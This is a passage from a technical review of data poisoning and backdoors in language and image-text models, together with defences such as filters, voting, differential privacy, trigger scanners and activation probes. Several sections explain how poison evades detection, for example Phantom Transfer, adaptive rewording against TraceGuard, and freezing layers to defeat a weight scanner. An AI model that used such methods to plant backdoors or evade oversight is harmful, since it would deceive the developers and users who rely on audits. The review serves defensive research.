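An attacker can therefore overcome a mediocre filter by posting more. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned comments, the attacker would need to post ten times as many, which would raise the earlier estimate from 6,300 comments to 63,000.

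Filtering is much more practical for fine-tuning data. If 250 samples in a set of 50,000 were poisoned, the same filter would wrongly flag only about 50 clean ones, and a person could read all 300 flagged samples in a day.

### TraceGuard

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, avoid training a model on the suspect data by using public CLIP encoders to compare images and their text. Their filter, published in September 2026, relies on the fact that a small amount of poison must push the model repeatedly in the same direction, so the poisoned samples usually have something in common. One of its six measurements is

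S(*i*) = (1/*k*) Σ_{j∈N(*i*)} e(*y*_i) · e(*y*_j)

Here N(*i*) is the set of the *k* images most similar to image *i*, with *k* set to 10, and e(*y*) is the embedding of an image's caption. The score is low when an image's caption differs from those of similar images, for example when a photo of a dog has a caption about a car. Other measurements detect phrases that recur across the corpus, or phrases whose deletion makes a caption fit its image better. TraceGuard ranks the samples by each measurement, finds those near the top of several rankings, and uses the data to set how many to remove.

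Across 19 attack set-ups, the newer filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best of the older filters in the comparison removed 46.9% of the poisoned samples and 23.0% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19 set-ups, the attack's success measure was at most 1% after training on the filtered data, although at least one of those attacks had barely worked without a defence.

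Recall has to be very high because an attack can still succeed with the little poison a filter misses. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 93.1% without the filter. Removing all of the poison cut the success rate to 1.55%.

TraceGuard also has trouble when poison is rare. In a test with varying amounts of poison, it missed the poison at all four rates below 5%. Carlini and colleagues' attack on web images needed a rate of only 0.00025%, so the 98.4% average is weak evidence of how well TraceGuard would work on web-scale data. TraceGuard also removed 5–10% of the samples from corpora with no poison, or 20% when the corpus mixed several sources.

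Attackers who know how the filter works can sometimes evade it. Varying both the images and the wording cut the filter's recall on one attack to 1%, but reduced the attack's success rate from 87.4% to 8.1%. In another attack, using two alternative phrasings cut recall to 12.7%, and the attack succeeded 16.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% when the attacker did not adapt.

### Asking a language model to read the data

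A developer can also have a language model judge every example. Furukawa and Oprea tried this against their crowdsourcing attack, which makes a fine-tuned model reveal other users' questions. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones. The judge caught 4.1% of the poisoned examples, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, slightly worse than picking at random.

They also tried three anomaly detectors, set to flag the most unusual 2% of the samples. The best result came from running a detector called CVDD on the responses alone. It caught 38.8% of the poison, and 36.9% of the samples it flagged were poisoned. Most other settings caught no poison.

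These filters look for strange or inappropriate text, and a request for a practice question is neither. But the response in each poisoned exchange repeats a question that the attacker submitted elsewhere as a prompt, so a search for text that appears as a prompt in one record and a response in another might find many of the pairs. An attacker who learned of this check could reword one copy to avoid detection.

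### Subliminal learning

Judges can at least find poison if its meaning is suspicious. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 discovery by Cloud and colleagues that training data can pass on a trait without any suspicious meaning. For example, they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although its training data never mentioned them.

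Subliminal learning worked reliably when teacher and student were the same OpenAI model, but Draganov and colleagues note that it almost disappeared when Qwen trained on numbers generated by GPT-4o. They add that it was unclear whether such an attack could hide in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues addressed both problems in *Phantom Transfer*. They replaced the numbers with Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 ordinary instructions, and used Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1 as the teacher. They prompted the teacher to love one of four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to answer briefly. In one sample, the teacher answered "Explain what an API is" with "A software intermediary."

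The researchers then deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 search patterns for the target. They also had GPT-5.1-mini check each remaining sample three times, and deleted the sample if any check found even slight favourable sentiment. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.

They fine-tuned four students on it: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. To measure success, they asked each student 50 versions of "Name your favourite ..." and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on clean data almost never did. Nearly every combination of teacher, student and target worked, though GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset. Results varied widely in later tests on three more students. The Reagan dataset worked 96% of the time on Qwen3-14B but only 6% on Gemma-4-12B.

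The researchers tested 11 data-level defences. Some used information that a real defender would be unlikely to have. The informed judge, for example, was told the target, the method and the teacher. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target after training on the filtered or rewritten data.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
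| Unusual word frequencies | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Same, compared with clean answers from the same teacher | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Fully informed judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
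| Isolation forest, an outlier detector | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on samples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

One of the 11 is the random control, so there were ten defences. With only about 50 questions per figure, differences of ten points could be chance. For this student, paraphrasing cut success by more than half for three of the four targets, so the paper's description of the reductions as "marginal" is hard to accept here. Paraphrasing had less effect on the larger GPT-4.1, which still named Reagan 60% of the time, down from 80% in the control.

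The judges and word counts work on other attacks. Both found every sample that contained an unusual trigger word, and the informed judge removed every sample from two attacks that hide messages in a code. But it flagged only 1.4–5.8% of the Phantom Transfer samples.

This figure is low partly because the researchers had already used GPT-5.1-mini, the same model that served as the judge, to delete suspicious samples from the dataset. A real attacker could filter samples this way with any public model, but a defender with a better or different judge might find more poisoned samples.

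The tests of spectral signatures and clustering also provide weaker evidence than they appear to. Both methods search for a poisoned minority within a clean majority, but the paper's datasets were fully poisoned unless otherwise stated. The researchers also took the features from a general-purpose text encoder, whereas Tran and colleagues needed a network trained on the suspect data.

Nobody knows what carries the preference, but Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different families learn similar associations between a target and certain ways of phrasing things. In one test, the student named the target over 50% of the time when trained on a dataset built from very open-ended prompts, but less than 20% of the time when trained on datasets built from moderately open-ended ones. This fits the idea, because a more open-ended prompt gives the teacher more choice of wording. However,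 when they made a teacher openly favour the target by altering its internal activations, the resulting data usually worked less well than the subtle version, which they found confusing.

### Backdoors and audits

Phantom Transfer can also plant a backdoor. The researchers had a pro-Reagan model reword the prompts and a pro-Catholic model write the answers, then mixed 25,000 of these samples with 25,000 clean ones. The students named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when a question mentioned Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed this effect. The reverse, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the payload, worked much less well.

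Next, they audited the finished models. In Petri, an automated auditing tool, one language model questions the model being tested and another scores the conversation. Its scores barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Asking direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked better on poisoned models without a trigger. GPT-5, used as the judge, flagged every one of these tests, but it also flagged 30% of tests of a clean model. A third method, which has the model continue an answer that begins with words such as "My loyalty is to", gave mixed results. Both direct questions and forced openings did much worse on models with a trigger.

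The poison's survival makes this attack look more practical than it is. An attacker would have to supply most of the fine-tuning data, because success depended on the share of poisoned samples, not their number. That could happen if a developer trained on a published dataset or bought answers from a compromised model. The payload, naming Reagan as a favourite president, was also mild, and the paper did not test whether the method can teach a model to do something as harmful as running a malicious command. The open-weight students were trained with LoRA, a low-compute method. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the original effect to LoRA, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment while training all of the weights.

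### Poison that never contains its trigger

A defender who learned the trigger could normally search the data for it. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that this search can fail too. They designed their method to let the owner of a text collection prove that someone had trained a model on it. The owner invents a secret prompt of random tokens and a secret response, then plants text that contains neither but teaches the model to link them.

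The method is a text version of the gradient matching that Geiping and colleagues used on images. It searches for a poisoned text *p* that maximises

cos(∇L(secret response | secret prompt), ∇L(*p*))

so that training on *p* changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret would. Words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so Bouaziz and colleagues let the program adjust the probability of every token at every position, then drew the text from the final probabilities.

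The researchers trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. In one test with the 360-million-parameter model, poison made up 0.003% of the training tokens, and there were four secrets, each with a one-token response. The researchers checked whether the right token was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, an unpoisoned model has about a 0.04% chance of meeting this test for one secret, and roughly a 3 in 100 trillion chance for all four. The reported p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴ matches success on all four. Scores on ordinary benchmarks did not change noticeably.

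A payload that ranks among the model's top 20 choices is enough to prove ownership, but an attacker would usually need it to rank first. The method also requires knowledge of the model's architecture and tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. It selects the poison's tokens for their gradient, not their meaning, so the poison probably reads like nonsense, and a filter for badly written text might remove it even if nobody running the filter knew the secret.

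### What filters catch and what they miss

Filters work best when a sample contains something out of place, such as a wrong label, a rare trigger word or a harmful answer in a set of maths problems. Documents that state a rule, like those in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, may also be detectable if they repeatedly pair the same strange string with the same command. When the trigger is an ordinary file path, these documents would be much harder to tell from real technical documentation.

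Filters mostly miss poisoned data when each sample is acceptable on its own and the samples have an effect only in combination. Phantom Transfer is the clearest case, but Geiping and colleagues' altered images and false claims about a brand are hard to filter for the same reason. A better judge may not help much, because a short, correct answer about APIs contains nothing to flag. Knowing who produced such data, and with which model, is more useful.

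## Can training be made to tolerate poison?

Data filters, like the checks on incoming answers in decentralised reinforcement learning, are meant to keep poison out of training. Other defences limit how much any poison that gets through can change the model. Certified defences come with a proof that a certain number of poisoned samples can't change a given result, whatever those samples contain.

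### Splitting the data and taking a vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain such a proof by training many small models instead of one. A fixed rule assigns each training sample to one of several parts, using only the sample's content. They train a separate classifier on each part and choose the class with the most votes.

If an attacker inserts one sample, it lands in one part and can affect only one classifier. At worst, that classifier switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has *n*_1 votes and the runner-up *n*_2, the answer can't change unless the attacker inserts more than *r* samples, where

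*r* = ⌊(*n*_1 − *n*_2 − *t*) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

With 1,000 parts and a vote of 700 to 300, the gap is 400, so *r* is 200, or 199 if the runner-up would win a tie. Altering an existing sample can change two votes, because the new version may be assigned to a different part. The vote therefore tolerates only about 100 altered samples.

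A developer can do this calculation on data that already contains poison. If the vote is 700 to 300 and the attacker inserted fewer than 200 samples, classifiers trained without those samples would have chosen the same class. That class may still be wrong, because the proof shows only that the poison didn't change the result. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the protection extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't also fool models trained on clean data.

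The drawback is that each classifier in the example learns from only a thousandth of the data. The last column of the table shows how many images can be inserted or deleted while the vote stays provably correct on half of the test images.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
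| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Digits are easy enough to classify that 3,000 poor classifiers can vote accurately together. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, splitting the training data into more parts made the guarantee worse. More parts raise the highest possible value of *r*, which is half the number of parts, but classifiers trained on so little data often disagree, which shrinks the gap in votes between the top two classes.

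The results are much better if the attacker can only change labels. Every classifier can then learn from all the images without their labels, and use only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 parts, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels. It would suit a developer who collects the images and hires strangers to label them, but it gives no protection against planted images.

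*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each sample to train several classifiers in a planned overlap. Further improvement may be limited. If a classifier needs *m* samples to be accurate, a dataset of *N* samples can train only *N*/*m* accurate classifiers, so their vote tolerates at most half that number of poisoned samples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, no defence can beat voting by more than a constant factor, provided the classifiers learn from as few samples as possible.

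### Voting on text

Guaranteed protection against the 250 documents that can plant a backdoor would require at least 500 models, and they would all have to agree. Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 500 models would give each one 520 million, which by the same Chinchilla ratio suits a model of only 26 million parameters.

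Voting also doesn't work directly on free text, because 500 models asked for a summary will write 500 different summaries. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) has the models vote on one token at a time, and each model then continues from the winning token. The guarantee for the whole answer is only as strong as the guarantee for its closest vote, and close votes are probably common in prose, where several words often fit equally well.

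The researchers tested this on OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model. They poisoned 10% of a preference dataset with an existing attack that inserts a chosen subject into the model's answers. They then compared one model trained on all the data with 20 models each trained on a twentieth of it. The table gives attack success rates at a low and a high sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is.

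| Subject | One model, low | 20 models, low | One model, high | 20 models, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 9.1% | 0.0% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Donald Trump | 35.7% | 1.5% | 47.0% | 1.9% |
| Starbucks | 24.3% | 1.6% | 37.1% | 3.0% |

The proof doesn't explain this result, because 20 voting models can guarantee protection against at most ten inserted samples, far fewer than 10% of a normal preference dataset. A more likely explanation is that a majority vote suppresses any behaviour that fewer than half of the models show, and this attack succeeded less than half the time on a single model. A stronger attack that worked on most of the 20 models could survive the vote. The defence also has to run 20 models for every token, which would be expensive in a commercial chatbot.

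### Limiting each example's influence

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. Researchers developed it to protect people whose records are in the data, but *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) showed that it also limits poisoning.

Private training includes random noise, so the same data can produce different models. Let *A* be any outcome, such as the finished model having a backdoor. A privacy parameter of ε means that changing one example multiplies the probability of *A* by at most e^ε. Changing *k* examples, one after another, applies this factor *k* times:

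P(*A* with poison) ≤ e^(*k*ε) · P(*A* without poison)

With *k* = 250 and ε = 0.01, the factor is e^2.5, or about 12. If clean training had a 1% chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, poison could raise it to about 12% at most. A one-in-a-million chance would stay below 13 in a million. Unlike a filter, the bound holds however well the attacker hides the poison.

Developers usually make training private by changing how each gradient step works:

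step ∝ Σ_i *g*_i · min(1, *C*/‖*g*_i‖) + noise

Here *g*_i is the gradient from example *i*. If it is longer than *C*, training shrinks it to that length, and the noise then hides most of what any one example contributed. Poisoned samples therefore no longer gain extra influence from their unusually large gradients.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-parameter model from Google, which at its release was the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its ε is 2, which is 200 times looser than in the example. At that value, the bound allows three poisoned examples to turn a 1% chance into a certainty. For 250 poisoned examples the factor is e^500, a number with 218 digits, so the bound gives no protection.

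VaultGemma's guarantee also applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to whole documents. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, enough to fill 410 sequences. Even with ε = 0.01, counting sequences instead of documents would raise the factor from about 12 to about 60.

The model is much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size, even with this loose guarantee:

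| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 |

Its developers compare it to non-private models from about five years earlier. Training used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips and ran for 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each. That is roughly 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or over 2,000 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for a model of this size. The batches have to be very large so that the useful signal stands out from the noise.

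The model loses general knowledge because private training treats rare facts the same way as rare poison. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopaedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. VaultGemma's articles were less accurate than those of the ordinary Gemma models. So were those of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that had never seen the material.

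They also fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on articles about AI products that appeared after its pre-training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. After private fine-tuning with ε = 8, the share was 31.6%, so the model had learned nothing measurable about the new subjects. A fact had to appear several times before private training picked it up, and an attacker can also repeat poisoned examples.

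Differential privacy may be even harder to apply to larger models. Su, Guo and colleagues used it to fine-tune two image-and-text models, and report in *Bigger Is Not Better Under Differential Privacy* that optimisation failed on the larger one, which has 11 billion parameters. They varied the noise but kept the batch size, number of passes and other settings fixed, so better settings might have avoided the failure.

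In practice, private training may resist poison better than the bound suggests. Ma and colleagues' attacks on simple private learners did less damage than the theory allowed. VaultGemma's developers found no memorised text when they tested about a million training samples, whereas the ordinary Gemma models had all memorised some. This suggests that rare text leaves little trace in VaultGemma, but the developers did not test it with poison.

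### Using the speed of learning

Methods without a proof usually reduce accuracy less than those with one. Wang and Luan describe Anti-Backdoor Learning as a way to train a clean model directly on poisoned data. It takes advantage of how fast networks learn backdoors. The link between a fixed trigger and a fixed label is much simpler than the difference between a cat and a dog, so the loss on poisoned samples tends to fall early in training. The method sets aside the samples whose loss falls fastest, then reverses the training on them so that the model unlearns the link.

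This defence can miss poison that the model learns slowly. A clean-label poisoned image shows real features of its class, so its loss may fall no faster than an unpoisoned image's. Wang and Luan conclude that most training-time defences remain largely ineffective against clean-label and other stealthy backdoors.

The method would also be hard to use in pre-training. An image classifier trains on each sample dozens of times, which gives the defender a curve to measure, but a language model may train on a web document only once or twice.

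### Re-pairing images and captions

RoCLIP protects models like CLIP from false captions by replacing each image's caption, at intervals during training, with the caption from a random pool that best matches the image. A photo of a dog whose caption describes a car will probably get a caption about a dog. OTCCLIP, a later method, also changes the pairings. SafeCLIP, the defence proposed in *Better Safe than Sorry*, keeps the original pairs but teaches the model to link images with their captions only where the two already seem to match.

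Li and colleagues, who developed the TraceGuard filter, tested RoCLIP and SafeCLIP against newer attacks. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with the same model trained without a defence.

| Attack | RoCLIP: attack success | RoCLIP: clean performance | SafeCLIP: attack success | SafeCLIP: clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 0.0 | +25.5 | −0.1 | −2.6 |
| BadCLIP++ | −85.4 | −5.2 | −64.4 | −25.2 |
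| ToxicTextCLIP | −92.9 | −17.8 | −4.6 | −55.4 |
| MM-Poison | −20.8 | −59.0 | −19.8 | −74.5 |

RoCLIP had no effect on BadCLIP, which optimises its visual trigger to match the target text and uses natural captions. If the model already embeds such an image close to the attacker's text, re-pairing can't correct it, because the closest caption in the pool will probably be about the target too. That doesn't explain why RoCLIP worked so well against BadCLIP++, the newer version of the attack.

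Against MM-Poison, RoCLIP lowered attack success, but the model lost most of its usefulness. TraceGuard lowered attack success nearly as much (by 19.8 points) and reduced clean performance by only 0.5 points. However, the first three attacks in the table used only 100,000 image-text pairs, and both training methods might do less harm in a full-sized run, where the pool of suitable captions is larger.

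### Planting a backdoor to remove one

According to *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), defences that act during fine-tuning rely on custom training algorithms and a supply of clean samples. Several recent defences for language models instead have the developer add their own poison. *P2P* (2025) plants developer-controlled backdoors meant to override the attacker's. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) also uses defensive poison, and does not require the developer to know the attacker's trigger or payload. An earlier method for generative models required the developer to know which part of the model's behaviour the attacker was targeting.

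*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) works in two steps. The developer first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data mixed with samples that teach a harmless dummy backdoor:

*D*_train = *D*_clean ∪ *D*_poison ∪ *D*_dummy

The developer can't tell the first two sets apart, but knows exactly what is in the third. A second round of fine-tuning then removes the dummy backdoor. If both backdoors use the same internal mechanism, this should weaken the attacker's too.

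That assumption may not hold for every payload. In *ProjLens*, a backdoor that made the model refuse to answer almost entirely stopped working when one component of the weight changes was removed, but a backdoor that added an extra sentence was unaffected. Removing a dummy backdoor that triggers refusals might therefore not remove one that inserts an advertisement.

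## Can a poisoned model be detected, repaired or contained?

Someone who downloads a model usually gets the weights without the training data, so they cannot use data filters or safer training methods. They can still look for a backdoor in the model, try to remove it, or limit the damage it could do.

### Reconstructing the trigger

In a backdoored image classifier, a small patch is enough to move any image into the attacker's class. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, search for such patches. For each class *y*_t, a program places a pattern Δ on clean images *x* through a mask *m*, whose values run from 0 (pixel unchanged) to 1 (pixel replaced):

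*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

It then looks for the *m* and Δ that minimise

L(*y*_t, f(*x*′)) + λ · |*m*|

The first term is low when the classifier f puts the altered images in class *y*_t. The second, the sum of the mask's values, is low when the patch is small. The program adjusts λ so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

This search finds a patch for every class, even in a clean model, because covering enough of an image always changes the answer. The sign of a backdoor is a class that needs a much smaller patch than the others:

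anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD is the median distance between the patch sizes and their median. Suppose nine classes need patches of 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80 pixels, and the tenth needs 15. The median is 69 and the MAD is 6.5, so the tenth class has an index of 54 / (1.4826 × 6.5) ≈ 5.6. Neural Cleanse flags patches that are smaller than the median and have an index above 2.

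Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers, four of them made with the BadNets method. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were below 2. The test is less precise about which class the attacker chose. In a model that recognises 1,283 faces, it flagged the attacker's target and 23 other people.

An attacker can make the patch harder to single out. On traffic signs, the test failed when the trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, or when more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can get stuck before it finds a real trigger, and can find a working patch for a class nobody poisoned. In one case, the "trigger" for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, points out that such searches assume a fixed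 pattern and miss triggers such as an image style.

The method doesn't carry over directly to language models. A chatbot has no short list of classes to test one by one, and a program can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. Clean models also have many harmless "triggers". *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of a request to respond in Spanish, which changes a model's behaviour much as a backdoor trigger does.

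### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search by extracting likely triggers from the model itself. The scanner, which Microsoft published in February, works because backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned samples more precisely than clean ones.

The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue with 510 different sampling settings. The outputs often include whole poisoned samples. A program collects the strings that recur, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates

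score = average of (γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence)

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. A real trigger should make all three terms low. L_attention is low when the model largely ignores the candidate string while processing the rest of the prompt. L_entropy is low when the output becomes very predictable, and L_divergence is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's answers.

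The attention signal helps only when the prompt contains the right candidate. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that on clean inputs, the average spread of attention was about the same in clean and backdoored models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones:

| Models | Flagged |
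|---|---|
| Backdoor that repeats a fixed hostile sentence | 36 of 41 (88%) |
| Backdoor that writes insecure code | 5 of 6 |
| No backdoor | 0 of 13 |

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The false-alarm rate matters on a public hub, where nearly all models are presumably clean.

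The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger did so about half the time. One of the five successes on insecure code came from a string that didn't resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model not to respond to partial or approximate triggers.

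The researchers' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload is only partly true. Its last step used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so a payload such as biased product advice would need its own measure. Microsoft (2026) says the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Nobody has tried it on models that process images or sound.

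The backdoors in these tests came from fine-tuning, and the researchers trained their own 45 models until the loss stopped improving. The scanner may recover much less of any poison that a model sees only once or twice during pre-training. Web pages also don't contain the markers that the scanner uses as its prompt, so a backdoor from pre-training could be harder to extract with that prompt.

### Searching for a known payload

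A defender who knows what behaviour to look for has an easier task. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test how much this knowledge helps. In their tests, the defender has the weights and knows the payload, such as answering harmful requests, but has no clean copy of the model and no training data.

Methods that optimise a prompt to produce the payload found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Trying tokens one at a time worked better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 candidates to roughly 150 prompts and ranked them by attack success rate, and the planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. But they had put the trigger in the list of candidates, so this shows only that a defender could recognise a trigger they had already thought to try. A trigger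 that is a whole phrase, topic or writing style would be much harder to include in such a list.

Many other tokens also made the poisoned models comply with harmful requests, and in one 4-billion-parameter model the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. A model that so many random tokens can jailbreak is suspicious, although this sign applies mainly to backdoors that suppress refusals. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* also measured how each token changes the model's reliance on the weights involved in refusing. This method recovered 42% of triggers, while prompt optimisation recovered none.

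*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) describes a scanner that calculates a statistic from a model's weights, without running the model, and ranks one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary. Attackers who knew about the scanner could evade it completely. In one test, they excluded the layers it scans from the poisoned training and filled them with other values, and it found none of 16 triggers. The backdoor still worked every time in the eight models where those values were random noise. In another test, they added the scanner's statistic to the training loss as a penalty. The scanner again found no triggers, and attack success stayed at 100%.

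Both of those attackers controlled the training. Someone who only adds poisoned samples can't freeze layers or change the loss, so the scanner may be more useful against data poisoning than these failures suggest.

### Reading the model's activations

Instead of searching for the trigger, a defender can watch the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. In 2024, Anthropic tested this on the *Sleeper Agents* models. The researchers took a question asking whether the model is a helpful AI, followed once by "no" and once by "yes", and recorded the activations *a* at the last token of each. The difference gives a direction *d*, and the score of any later prompt *x* is its projection onto that direction:

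*d* = *a*(no) − *a*(yes), score(*x*) = *a*(*x*) · *d*

The score separated prompts that activate the backdoor from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that activates the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't, so guessing gives 50%. The researchers needed no examples of the trigger or the payload. The same method did not separate the two kinds of prompt in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor.

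The probe worked so well partly because these backdoors were easy to detect in the models' internal activations. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, coding prompts differed most in whether the model was about to write insecure code. Anthropic warned that the backdoors might have been this easy to detect because of how the researchers inserted them.

Results on a less artificial backdoor are weaker. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model whose trigger is an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. To test the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, the researchers sampled 512 outputs from the model without a prompt, and only one was related to the trigger. Their own activation-based score ranked that output second, between a string of digits and an arithmetic statement. The output was an ordinary question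 about a book title, which wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The score pointed to the right subject but didn't find the trigger, and a reviewer could easily have dismissed the output as noise.

Even a good probe raises the alarm only when the trigger appears, so it doesn't show in advance that a model has a backdoor. As with data filters, false alarms could far outnumber correct ones, because triggers are rare. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an attacker who knows the probe could train a backdoor that avoids it.

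Detecting a trigger inside a model also doesn't show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language, while switching off certain others suppressed the backdoor.

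### Repairing the model

Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, removes neurons that contribute little on clean data and then fine-tunes the rest. It relies on the backdoor using neurons that are otherwise mostly idle. In the best cases, fine-pruning reduced attack success to 0% and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. But when Wang and colleagues tried it on their traffic-sign model, accuracy fell rapidly.

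Using the reconstructed trigger to choose which neurons to remove worked better. Removing about 30% of the neurons in one layer of the traffic-sign model cut attack success from 97.4% to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points. On a face model, the same approach made the reconstructed trigger fail most of the time, but the attacker's real trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time because the two triggers activated different neurons. A defender who tested only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the repair had mostly worked.

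Retraining was more reliable. Wang and colleagues took a sample of clean images, usually a tenth of the training data, and added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of them without changing the labels. One pass through this sample taught the model to ignore the trigger. The table compares this with one pass through clean images alone.

| Model | Attack success before repair | After clean images only | After images with the reconstructed trigger |
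|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% |
| Faces (YouTube) | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% |
| Faces (public figures) | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Faces, square trigger | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Clean training barely affected the first four backdoors, which came from poisoned data, but it easily disrupted the last two, which the attacker planted by retuning selected neurons. Knowing the trigger, at least roughly, therefore matters most for backdoors that data poisoning creates.

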